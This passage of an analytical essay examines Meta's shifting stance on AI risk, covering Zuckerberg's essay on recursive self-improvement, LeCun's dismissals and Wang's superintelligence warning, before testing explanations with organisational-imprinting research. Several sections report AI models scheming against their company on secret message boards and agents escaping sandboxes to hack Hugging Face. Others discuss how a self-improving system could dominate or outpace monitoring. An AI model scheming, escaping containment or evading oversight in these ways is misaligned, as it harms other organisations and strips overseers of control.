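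Zuckerberg's test of alignment therefore measures whether people are satisfied so far, and a deceptive system would pass it as easily as an honest one.

### How much computing power to give to self-improving AI

Zuckerberg is most candid about the danger when he discusses recursive self-improvement. He says that a lab that refuses to devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind, but a lab that succeeds at it could overtake everybody else.

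He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. If it were 100 times as efficient as all other systems, it would need only 1/101 of the world's computing power, just under 1%, to match everyone else combined. A company with that share could end up with the single dominant superintelligence that Zuckerberg fears.

His remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build so much capacity that they can devote enough to self-improvement "to remain competitive" and still use the "significant majority" for people's goals. Suppose they devote 80% to people's goals and 20% to self-improving AI, which then becomes 100 times as efficient. If the agents working for people receive the same improvement, they keep their advantage of four to one. If they don't, the self-improving AI is ahead by 25 to one (2,000 to 80).

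So the split matters much less than how quickly a company passes on each discovery, which Zuckerberg doesn't discuss. Meta would want to pass improvements on quickly because they would save it a lot of money, but somebody would first have to check that an improvement designed by an AI was safe. A more careful check would let the self-improving system keep its lead for longer.

Zuckerberg also writes in the essay that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals, and that this is not inherently harmful as long as the overall balance of power favours people. LeCun would probably have rejected this claim, because he wanted engineers to set a machine's objectives in advance. Zuckerberg accepts that some machines will have goals of their own and relies on other machines to contain them. He says labs should watch such a system's objectives carefully and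 "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they see any sign of harmful behaviour, but he doesn't say what those adjustments would be or how rival companies would agree on them.

### What Zuckerberg would and would not slow down

Near the end of his discussion of American leadership, Zuckerberg writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting national security problem than any specific problem in the technology's development. Taken literally, this claim covers even a permanent loss of human control, which would be at least as bad for Americans as being second to China. He probably wasn't thinking of extinction when he wrote the sentence, even though the essay elsewhere calls humanity's control over AI the ultimate question.

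His policy proposals follow the same ranking:

- Labs should give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through its training, so that officials can prepare for new dangers before the release.
- They should also lend the government engineers to repair critical computer systems.
- The government should avoid a rigid review period, because delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

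He allows that more time might lead to safer solutions when American labs are more than a few months ahead. But he also calls a two-month lead incredibly valuable and expects competitors to copy innovations within months, so by his own account the labs would seldom have much extra time.

Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He offered one concrete check on Meta, which would give its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review whether each release met them. That goes beyond the April framework, which let Wang or the director of alignment and risk approve a release. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or remove those directors, so they could stop Wang from releasing a model more easily than they could stop Zuckerberg.

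### Critics of the essay and the calls for pacing

Critics responded almost immediately. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called Meta's path "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" in a statement to Fortune (2026). He wanted governments to pause advanced AI development and steer companies towards tools that people can control. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had spent most of his essay saying that Meta would empower individuals.

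Platformer argued that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, in which the danger was that someone else might monopolise AI. It said the urgent question was whether people could control the systems at all, citing recent revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

That criticism is slightly unfair, because he does discuss an AI escaping human control and gives a rough account of how a small system could become dominant. But it is right about his remedies. Nearly all of his recommendations would change who has AI, and few would make any particular system easier to correct or stop.

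The gap between Zuckerberg and his competitors became more visible in September. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for "pacing" AI development, while Zuckerberg was conspicuously absent. A month earlier he had written that a short delay could cost America its lead, which would explain his absence. Yank-Jacobs also notes that Altman and Amodei had publicly worried about runaway AI since the 2010s, while Zuckerberg had no comparable record.

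Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, names Meta among the labs connected with a statement on automated AI development. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that development. But the chief scientists, founders and chief executives Clark mentions come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

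### LeCun in October 2026

LeCun, now chairman of AMI Labs, was more dismissive than anyone still at Meta. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, he said he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), whose title is LeCun's description of Amodei.

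In one of the incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do, but their sandboxes, closed environments that should keep a program away from other computers, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

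Poor sandboxes may well explain how the agents got out, but they don't make the incident reassuring. In 2023 LeCun had counted on developers to test powerful systems in closed environments first, and by 2026 he was saying that some of the best-funded labs in the world couldn't build those environments properly.

In his remark about the agents, he also concedes something to Russell, whose coffee-fetching robot likewise does exactly what its owner asked. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company while following instructions, they are closer to Russell's example than to an ordinary software fault. A leaky sandbox also would not explain why models schemed on secret message boards, though a better one might have limited the damage.

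Zuckerberg had drawn a different lesson from the same attack in Meta's August essay, where he cited Hugging Face as a company that relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities. The example supports his case for giving defenders good tools, but it doesn't address the fact that the attackers were AI agents that had escaped from their developer.

LeCun blamed some of the alarm on effective altruism, a movement concerned with the risks of AI. He called it "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI labs have a paranoia that leads to bad decisions. He had questioned the motives behind such warnings for years, and in 2023 he accused closed labs of using fear to capture regulators. If the labs' staff are sincerely paranoid, as he now said, cynical lobbying explains less of what the labs do.

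On 12 October, LeCun told an industrial AI event in Seoul that the idea of AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he also opposed calls to slow development. He argued that an all-powerful system cannot appear suddenly because AI advances gradually in many fields, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft.

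In his Seoul remarks, LeCun said that AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In 2024 he had listed mathematics among the things LLMs were not good for. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so the exception covers much of the work a system would need to do to improve its successors. LeCun could answer that research also takes judgement about which experiments to run, and that skill in mathematics and software does not guarantee that judgement.

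He also said developers can fine-tune LLMs to keep them from giving dangerous answers. This is more comforting than his earlier position, but it relies on a method he used to consider inadequate. He still thought robots would need an entirely new kind of AI, able to predict what will happen next and do things it was never trained to do.

### Wang's essay of 22 November 2026

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

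Wang responded on X on 22 November with an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that Alpöge had done it with "an alien mind that we don't understand" and that building an atomic bomb was a homework problem by comparison. He believed that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, but that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still held them back (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

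The proof is strong evidence for part of this, because it shows that an AI system can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, at least with a mathematician guiding it. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AI research, where no program can immediately check whether an idea is right. Wang partly allows for this difference, since he lists experimentation among the remaining obstacles. But he treats it as something people will overcome, and gives no date for that in the passages Lichtenberg quotes.

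Wang then said it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also quotes him as saying it is "equally hard" to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than they are in every field.

Constraints might solve the first problem. The second is more serious for Meta because Wang attached no such condition to it. If he is right, a company could build that superintelligence slowly and carefully, and people would still probably lose control of it. The claim is hard to test because there is no unit for measuring "1,000 times smarter". But Wang heads a division named after superintelligence, and taken at face value, his claim means that reaching some versions of his goal would be a mistake.

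Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, adds that part of the reason for his concern is that AI could carry out research faster than people can understand or monitor it. This would weaken monitoring after deployment, one of the two safeguards Meta's framework relies on to prevent loss of control.

Wang did not conclude that disaster was certain. He criticised the industry's assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is building it safely, which he called "lazy thinking". He rejected any "handover" of society to AI and wanted technology that gives people more agency. According to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), he also urged companies to prioritise safety, alignment and security alongside technical progress.

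Wang's criticism applies at least partly to Zuckerberg, who wrote in the Wall Street Journal as if the arrival of superintelligence were settled and asked only who would have access to it. Wang may not have been thinking of that article. Both men want AI that leaves individuals with more power, but Wang said there was still a choice about which path to take.

### The reaction and Wang's clarification

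The post had more than 8 million views in its first half day. Jon Favreau, who wrote speeches for President Obama, called it madness and said elected officials should do everything possible to stop the labs from handing control to superintelligent machines. Megyn Kelly, a commentator on the right, asked how many more warnings people needed before responding with the urgency this one deserved. Lichtenberg quotes both of them.

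Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, said AI would take over many fields if people followed the path of least resistance, and that they should change course now. The journalist Jemele Hill compared the situation to a disaster film in which a scientist warns of a meteor and everyone else keeps writing grocery lists.

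Wang replied to Favreau that he was saying "this path is not inevitable". As evidence of Meta's good conduct, he cited its decision to delay Muse for months, its growing investment in safety, and Zuckerberg's call for all labs to use most of their computing power (the "vast majority", as quoted by Giella) to serve people.

This assurance is weaker than it sounds. Zuckerberg's essay also wanted labs to spend enough on recursive self-improvement to stay competitive, and even a tenth of the $145 billion that Meta might spend on capital projects in 2026 would be $14.5 billion. In Zuckerberg's own example, a self-improving system needs only a small fraction of the world's computing power to dominate, so reserving a majority for customers is not a safe limit.

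The exchange also does not mean that Meta supports a ban on recursive self-improvement. Wang posted the essay on his own account, and the press attributed its views to him. He warned against the "fully unconstrained" kind, which does not rule out self-improvement under constraints. Zuckerberg, who decides company policy, had said that Meta must be capable of recursive self-improvement.

Wang's warning is hard to explain as marketing, which is how LeCun usually explains such warnings. Wang was praising a result by a competitor's model, and what he said encouraged members of Congress to shut down his own project. He might have gained some credit for candour, but a company trying to sell Muse would hardly have promoted it this way.

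### Who holds which claim

By the end of November 2026, Zuckerberg no longer fully fitted the definition of a risk skeptic. He accepted that people might lose control of AI but rejected most of the measures that people who fear that outcome propose. Wang fitted the definition least of the three, and LeCun's basic position had barely changed.

| Claim | Zuckerberg | Wang | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
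| Superintelligence is near | Yes, people will use it within a few years | Yes, it "is arriving" | No sudden arrival; AI will advance gradually |
| AI can take over AI research | Expects self-improving AI and wants Meta to compete in it | Yes, all of it | Accepts only that AI goes beyond replaying knowledge in mathematics and software |
| People could lose control of AI | Yes, especially to a single dominant system | Yes, if self-improvement is unconstrained or AI becomes vastly more capable | No, this is science fiction |
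| Main source of danger | Concentrated power | The industry's default path | Poor engineering and bad security |
| Main remedy | Give everyone an agent and most computing power to people's goals | Constrain self-improvement and refuse a handover | Safety standards, better sandboxes and a new kind of AI |
| Labs should slow down | Generally no, because America could lose its lead | Defends delaying Muse; says the path is not inevitable | No |

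## Was the skepticism LeCun's imprint, Zuckerberg's own view or a business position?

By late 2026, Meta's leaders no longer shared LeCun's dismissal of existential risk. If he had left an imprint on the company, people there should have kept acting on his beliefs even when these no longer suited Meta. Research on other organisations gives some idea of how often a person's beliefs persist in this way, and who carries them on.

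### What researchers have found about imprints

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe began this line of research in 1965. He observed that organisations founded in the same period tend to resemble one another and to keep much of their original structure for decades. He thought an old structure might survive because tradition and vested interests protected it, because the organisation faced little competition, or because the structure was still the best way to do the job. The last possibility makes LeCun's influence hard to identify, since a practice he introduced would survive at Meta without any imprint if it still benefits the company.

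In a 2013 review of the later research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more narrowly. Under their definition, an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period, when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them after conditions change. They applied the definition to units and jobs inside firms as well as to whole firms, and allowed for more than one sensitive period.

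FAIR's sensitive period was presumably the first few years after December 2013, under LeCun. Meta's generative AI group had one in 2023, under Ahmad Al-Dahle, and MSL had one in 2025, under Zuckerberg and Wang. LeCun worked at the company during all three periods but led only FAIR.

The most detailed measurements come from Silicon Valley. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied 173 young technology companies, typically about six years old. They asked a founder of each company what organisational model he or she had had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive about the model at the time of the interview. They then coded the answers on three dimensions:

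- What ties employees to the company: affection for it, interesting work or money.
- How the company selects people: for skills it needs now, for long-term potential or for fit with its culture.
- How it controls their work: through colleagues and culture, professional standards, formal procedures or direct supervision.

About 70% of the founders had in mind one of five models, or something close to it, out of 36 possible combinations. In the "star" model, a company recruits elite people for their potential, gives them hard problems and trusts their professional judgement. It resembles academic science, and 42% of the medical-technology and research companies began with it, compared with under 2% of the others. FAIR, as LeCun described it, fits the star model closely.

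Among companies where a founder was still chief executive, 57% had kept the founders' original model on all three dimensions, compared with 23% of those where somebody else had taken over. On that evidence, Meta was most likely to keep Zuckerberg's ideas.

Baron and colleagues also measured how turnover changed when the model changed, using figures from 101 of the companies. If T is the percentage of staff who leave in a year and d is the number of dimensions that changed, their simplest equation is √T = 2.594 + 0.660d. By this equation, about 7% of staff leave each year if nothing has changed and about 21% if everything has. The article gives a much smaller difference, 3.9 percentage points, because it squares only the increase, not the whole expression.

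Replacing the chief executive went with higher turnover, but the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for changes in how the companies worked. So a leader's departure seems to have unsettled these companies mainly when it came with such changes.

Most of the people who left were long-serving employees. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was about 5.1 points higher. Baron and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They could not date the changes exactly, so in some companies high turnover may have come first and prompted a new model.

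Their closest parallel to Meta is a founder who stays on as chief executive but changes the company's model. Turnover in such companies appeared to be somewhat higher than in those where a newcomer made the change, perhaps because the founder reminded everyone how far the company had strayed. But this result was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and it concerns founders who abandoned their own model, whereas Zuckerberg mostly replaced someone else's.

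Burton and Christine Beckman later applied the idea to individual jobs. In young firms, when the first person in a job had an unusual background for it, later holders tended to leave sooner. Successors whose backgrounds resembled the first holder's stayed longer, even if those backgrounds would have been unusual for the same job elsewhere. Someone can therefore leave an imprint on a position without having founded the company, as LeCun could have done at Meta.

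LeCun's job was unusual because it combined a university chair with public argument and little management. Meta has not clearly given the same job to Zhao, Song or anyone else, so there is no clear successor to compare with him.

### Do people make the place?

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed another way for an organisation to keep its character. He argued in 1987 that "the attributes of people" fundamentally determine how an organisation behaves (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). People are attracted to organisations whose members are like them, organisations select applicants who resemble existing staff, and those who don't fit leave. Over time the staff become more alike.

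In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues tested the theory on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. As the theory predicts, managers' personalities differed between organisations by more than chance would explain.

Tests of the separate steps have found less support for them. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people choosing between job offers from the same two organisations. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one and those who chose the other. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between how alike people were in personality and whether they left.

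Similar people do seem to end up together, but it is less clear how. These studies also measured personality rather than opinions about technology, and nobody in them had to decide whether to work for a company whose chief scientist thought extinction risk was preposterous. Selection by belief might well be stronger than selection by personality in a field where people constantly argue about the danger, but that is a guess.

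Selection and imprinting can also work against each other. At the Silicon Valley study's average turnover of 13% a year, about 19% of the original staff would remain after twelve years. An outlook can last that long only if replacements share it or if it has become part of the organisation's routines. When Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI division around experts on LLMs, he interrupted the hiring of like-minded replacements.

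### What each explanation predicts

There are at least five explanations for what happened to Meta's position after LeCun left, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen once LeCun is gone | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's imprint | People at Meta keep his beliefs and routines, even where these cost the company something | Meta drops them when they become inconvenient |
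| Zuckerberg's own view | Policy follows Zuckerberg's opinions, whoever runs the AI division | Meta acts against an opinion he still holds |
| A business position | Policy changes with Meta's standing against its rivals and with what it has to sell | Meta gives away something it could sell for a good price |
| Selection | New hires hold different beliefs from the people who left | Newcomers and leavers turn out to agree |
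| Response to evidence | People who stayed change their minds | Only newcomers express the new view |

Much of the record doesn't help distinguish between the three explanations. LeCun's influence, Zuckerberg's own view or Meta's business interests could each have favoured releasing Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop. Better evidence comes from cases where LeCun held a view that Zuckerberg didn't share, or that Meta had a reason to abandon.

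California's new safety law is a further complication, since it might have forced some changes whatever anyone at Meta believed.

### Testing the old position part by part

Meta's position under LeCun combined several beliefs and practices, which did not all have the same outcome. The last column of the table is an inference from the public record, and neither Meta nor the people involved have confirmed it.

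| Part of the old position | By late 2026 | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are a dead end | Meta builds its AI products on LLMs | LeCun's own belief, which never governed Meta's spending |
| Talk of extinction is absurd | Meta's rules cover loss of control, but Zuckerberg still dislikes talk of "doom" | Zuckerberg's view for what remains; the law and new leaders for much of the change |
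| Publish by default | FAIR's papers reportedly need an extra review | LeCun's imprint on FAIR, weakened by commercial pressure |
| Open the weights | Meta opens some models and keeps its best one closed | A business position |
| Spread power widely | The main theme of Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay | Zuckerberg's view, which also suits Meta's business |

The belief that LLMs are a dead end is the easiest to attribute. Meta was investing heavily in LLMs even while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, so he had not persuaded the company. After 2025, Meta moved further from his view, because Zuckerberg hired people who wanted to build LLMs and several of those who preferred world models left with LeCun.

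LeCun's dismissal of extinction risk is a better test, because the safety framework of February 2025 came close to making it official policy. A written policy should outlast the people who agreed with it, but Meta revised this one after fourteen months. California's law explains part of the revision, but it didn't require the footnote about eventual catastrophe, which people who still shared LeCun's outlook would have been unlikely to add.

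It is harder to tell whether anyone changed their mind, and why. Wang had published his fears about superintelligence before Meta hired him, so his warnings reflect whom Meta hired rather than a change of mind. The staff who drafted the new framework may have been persuaded by evidence, since they probably knew some of Muse Spark's test results before its launch. But Meta has not said who they were or how long they had worked there.

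Zuckerberg is the most important person who stayed at Meta. He has changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive, and he said in 2025 that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, which looks like a response to evidence. But he was also recruiting for a superintelligence lab at the time, which gave him a reason to sound confident. LeCun saw the same public progress in AI and did not change his basic view. The evidence evidently was not enough to convince everyone, although LeCun was harder to convince because he had argued one side for a decade.

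Meta's old attitude survives mostly as a matter of temperament, which Zuckerberg already showed in 2014, when he tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. In an August 2026 essay published by Meta, he still found the industry "so filled with doom". He argues there that people have feared being left behind by every great advance and have come out of each with more prosperity, health and freedom. This argument has some force when applied to jobs but not to extinction, because any list of past technologies can only include ones that humanity survived.

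Zuckerberg's optimism has lasted even though LeCun lost his influence and the people around Zuckerberg began to talk about losing control of AI. He has adjusted it to allow for their concerns, but it would probably have faded if he had merely borrowed it from LeCun. LeCun may still have strengthened it.

#### Openness and Meta's interests

Open publication was LeCun's most distinctive contribution, but Meta began to publish less openly under commercial pressure while he still worked there. A strong influence on the people making decisions should have withstood that pressure, so his was either weak or limited to people who no longer made them.

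Facebook generally favoured openness before LeCun joined. It had released the Cassandra database in 2008 and started publishing its data-centre designs through Open Compute in 2011, more than two years before he arrived. Zuckerberg did not learn from LeCun that giving technology away can benefit the company. LeCun made the case for applying the same policy to research, and later to LLMs, over the objections of Meta's lawyers.

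The news coverage of August 2026 mostly supports a commercial explanation for open weights. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that the Llama models "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley" and that Meta then changed course. The South Korean news site inews24 says Meta turned to closed models because Llama's performance was disappointing, and interprets the return to openness as an attempt to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and compete with China's open models. Chan (2026) also notes in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals that did not share its approach.

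Meta's description of Muse Spark Open as "the most capable US open-weight model" fits this interpretation. The word "US" allows that Chinese models may be stronger, and it presents the release as helping the US compete with them.

Still, the commercial explanation works better as the claim that Meta gives away what it doesn't sell, which fits both Llama 3.1 and Muse Wonder. The simplest version, that Meta is open when it is behind and closed when it is ahead, doesn't fit some of its releases. Meta gave away Llama 3.1 when it thought the model could compete with the best, and kept Muse Spark closed although that model trailed its rivals in some respects.

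Even this version of the business explanation doesn't account for Muse Spark very well, and adjusting it further is risky because almost any company decision can be made to look profitable afterwards. Safety is a serious alternative explanation for Muse Spark, given how Meta had rated the model before adding safeguards.

Zuckerberg's position on distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, follows Meta's interests more closely. American officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. According to Chan, Zuckerberg wrote that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself. That principle helps companies whose rivals have better models and hurts the company with the best one. LeCun would probably agree with it, given his views on secrecy, so Zuckerberg's commitment to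 it would be tested only if Meta took the lead and its competitors started to copy Muse.

#### What spreading power now means

The wish to spread power is the part of Meta's position that best survived LeCun's departure. In 2026 Zuckerberg based his philosophy on much the same fear of concentrated control that LeCun had expressed in 2023. That fear may be the best candidate for a lasting influence of LeCun's on Zuckerberg himself.

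However, the two men do not mean quite the same thing. LeCun wanted open platforms that people could run and change. Zuckerberg supports those too, but much of what the August essay offers is access to a service run by Meta, with free versions for billions of people and extra computing power sold through an auction. Users would have a capable assistant, but Meta would still own the model and could change or withdraw it. Wide access therefore doesn't require open weights, so Meta can keep its best model closed without giving up the slogan.

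The argument also favours the kind of AI that Meta builds. According to Chan, Zuckerberg wrote that most other labs are building for companies, governments and other institutions, so the balance of power will favour institutions if those labs lead. Meta sells advertising to businesses but provides its services to individuals, so by this reasoning the world is safer if Meta wins.

None of this makes the argument wrong or insincere. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but calls him the last person to trust to deliver it. A policy that depends on one man's good intentions and also suits his company is hard to rely on, because outsiders can't tell what he would do if those intentions conflicted with the company's interests.

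LeCun's influence and Meta's interests are also connected. He had pressed for the first Llama release, which won Meta a following among developers and a reputation for openness. Both gave the company a commercial reason to return to open models in 2026, and people at Meta could act on that reason without sharing any of LeCun's beliefs. He therefore probably had a lasting effect on what Meta does, but it is not an imprint in the usual sense, and it will last only as long as openness is useful to the company.

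Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta's business had much use for LeCun's claims that LLMs are a dead end and that loss of control is a fantasy. If he had shaped the views of the company as a whole, his influence would show in these claims, but Meta's leaders now hold neither of them.

### Was FAIR imprinted even if Meta was not?

One could object that LeCun's imprint should be sought in the laboratory he founded rather than in Meta as a whole. Under Marquis and Tilcsik's definition, a unit can carry an imprint that the rest of the firm never had.

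The objection is probably right about publication. FAIR kept doing open research for seven years after LeCun stopped running it, under several different heads, and some of its members resented the extra review when it was introduced. This is what one would expect if the unit had adopted its founder's way of working.

The Silicon Valley study also suggests that Meta's interference would lead FAIR to lose staff faster. A publication review replaces some professional control with formal control. FAIR would still have recruited people for their potential and offered them interesting work, but it would no longer have fitted any of Baron and colleagues' five basic models. Five companies in the study had moved to a similar mixture from a star model or one based on employees' affection for the company. They lost staff significantly faster than companies that kept their original model.

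Five companies is a small sample, and the comparison with FAIR is loose. Joelle Pineau left before anyone reported the new review, and many others left because Meta cut their jobs. But the outcome was similar, since the lab lost many of its longtime staff. Some of them followed LeCun to AMI Labs, where FAIR's way of working may now be more likely to survive than at Meta.

LeCun constantly expressed skepticism about extinction risk, but there is little sign that FAIR as a body adopted it. A researcher could join for the freedom to publish, admire LeCun's work on vision and still think he was wrong in his dispute with Russell. Some of FAIR's staff may continue to see their former leader as a model for the group and repeat his arguments for years, but nobody has published evidence that they do.

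Even if LeCun made FAIR skeptical of extinction risk, that would explain little about Meta's policy, because the lab neither trains Meta's large models nor approves their release.

### How far the evidence goes

The Silicon Valley researchers could separate the effect of a new chief executive from that of a new model because they had 327 turnover records from 101 companies. The evidence here comes from one company, where LeCun's departure, Wang's arrival, Llama 4's failure and the California law all came within about a year, while AI itself improved rapidly. Their effects are hard to separate without a comparable case in which LeCun stayed or Llama 4 succeeded.

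The five parts of the old position are not five separate tests, because Zuckerberg had the final say on most of them and a single change in his thinking could have affected several at once. LeCun's departure tested whether Meta would keep his view without him. Zuckerberg never left, so his own view has not been tested in that way.

LeCun left Meta only about a year ago. Meta has since shown that it would drop a rule resembling his views, but his imprint may become clearer if conditions change again. If Meta's models ran into trouble, for example, its leaders might turn back to world models and to the people who learned to build them at FAIR. Some habits that look durable now may also still disappear.

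Most of the evidence about what those involved believed consists of public statements by people with a commercial interest, a position to defend or a dispute to settle. Their private views may differ.

There is also no known survey of Meta's staff on existential risk, from before or after LeCun left. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for the selection explanation, which is about the beliefs of hundreds of people. Nobody can measure those beliefs from the remarks of their three most famous colleagues. Without a survey, the case for selection depends almost entirely on Wang and Song, whose views were on record before Meta hired them.

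The evidence is strongest about what Meta did, because its rules, licences and releases are public and dated. That record makes it fairly clear that LeCun's two most distinctive beliefs no longer guide the company. The evidence is much weaker about why Zuckerberg still wants to spread AI widely, because his convictions and Meta's business interests have so far favoured nearly the same decisions.
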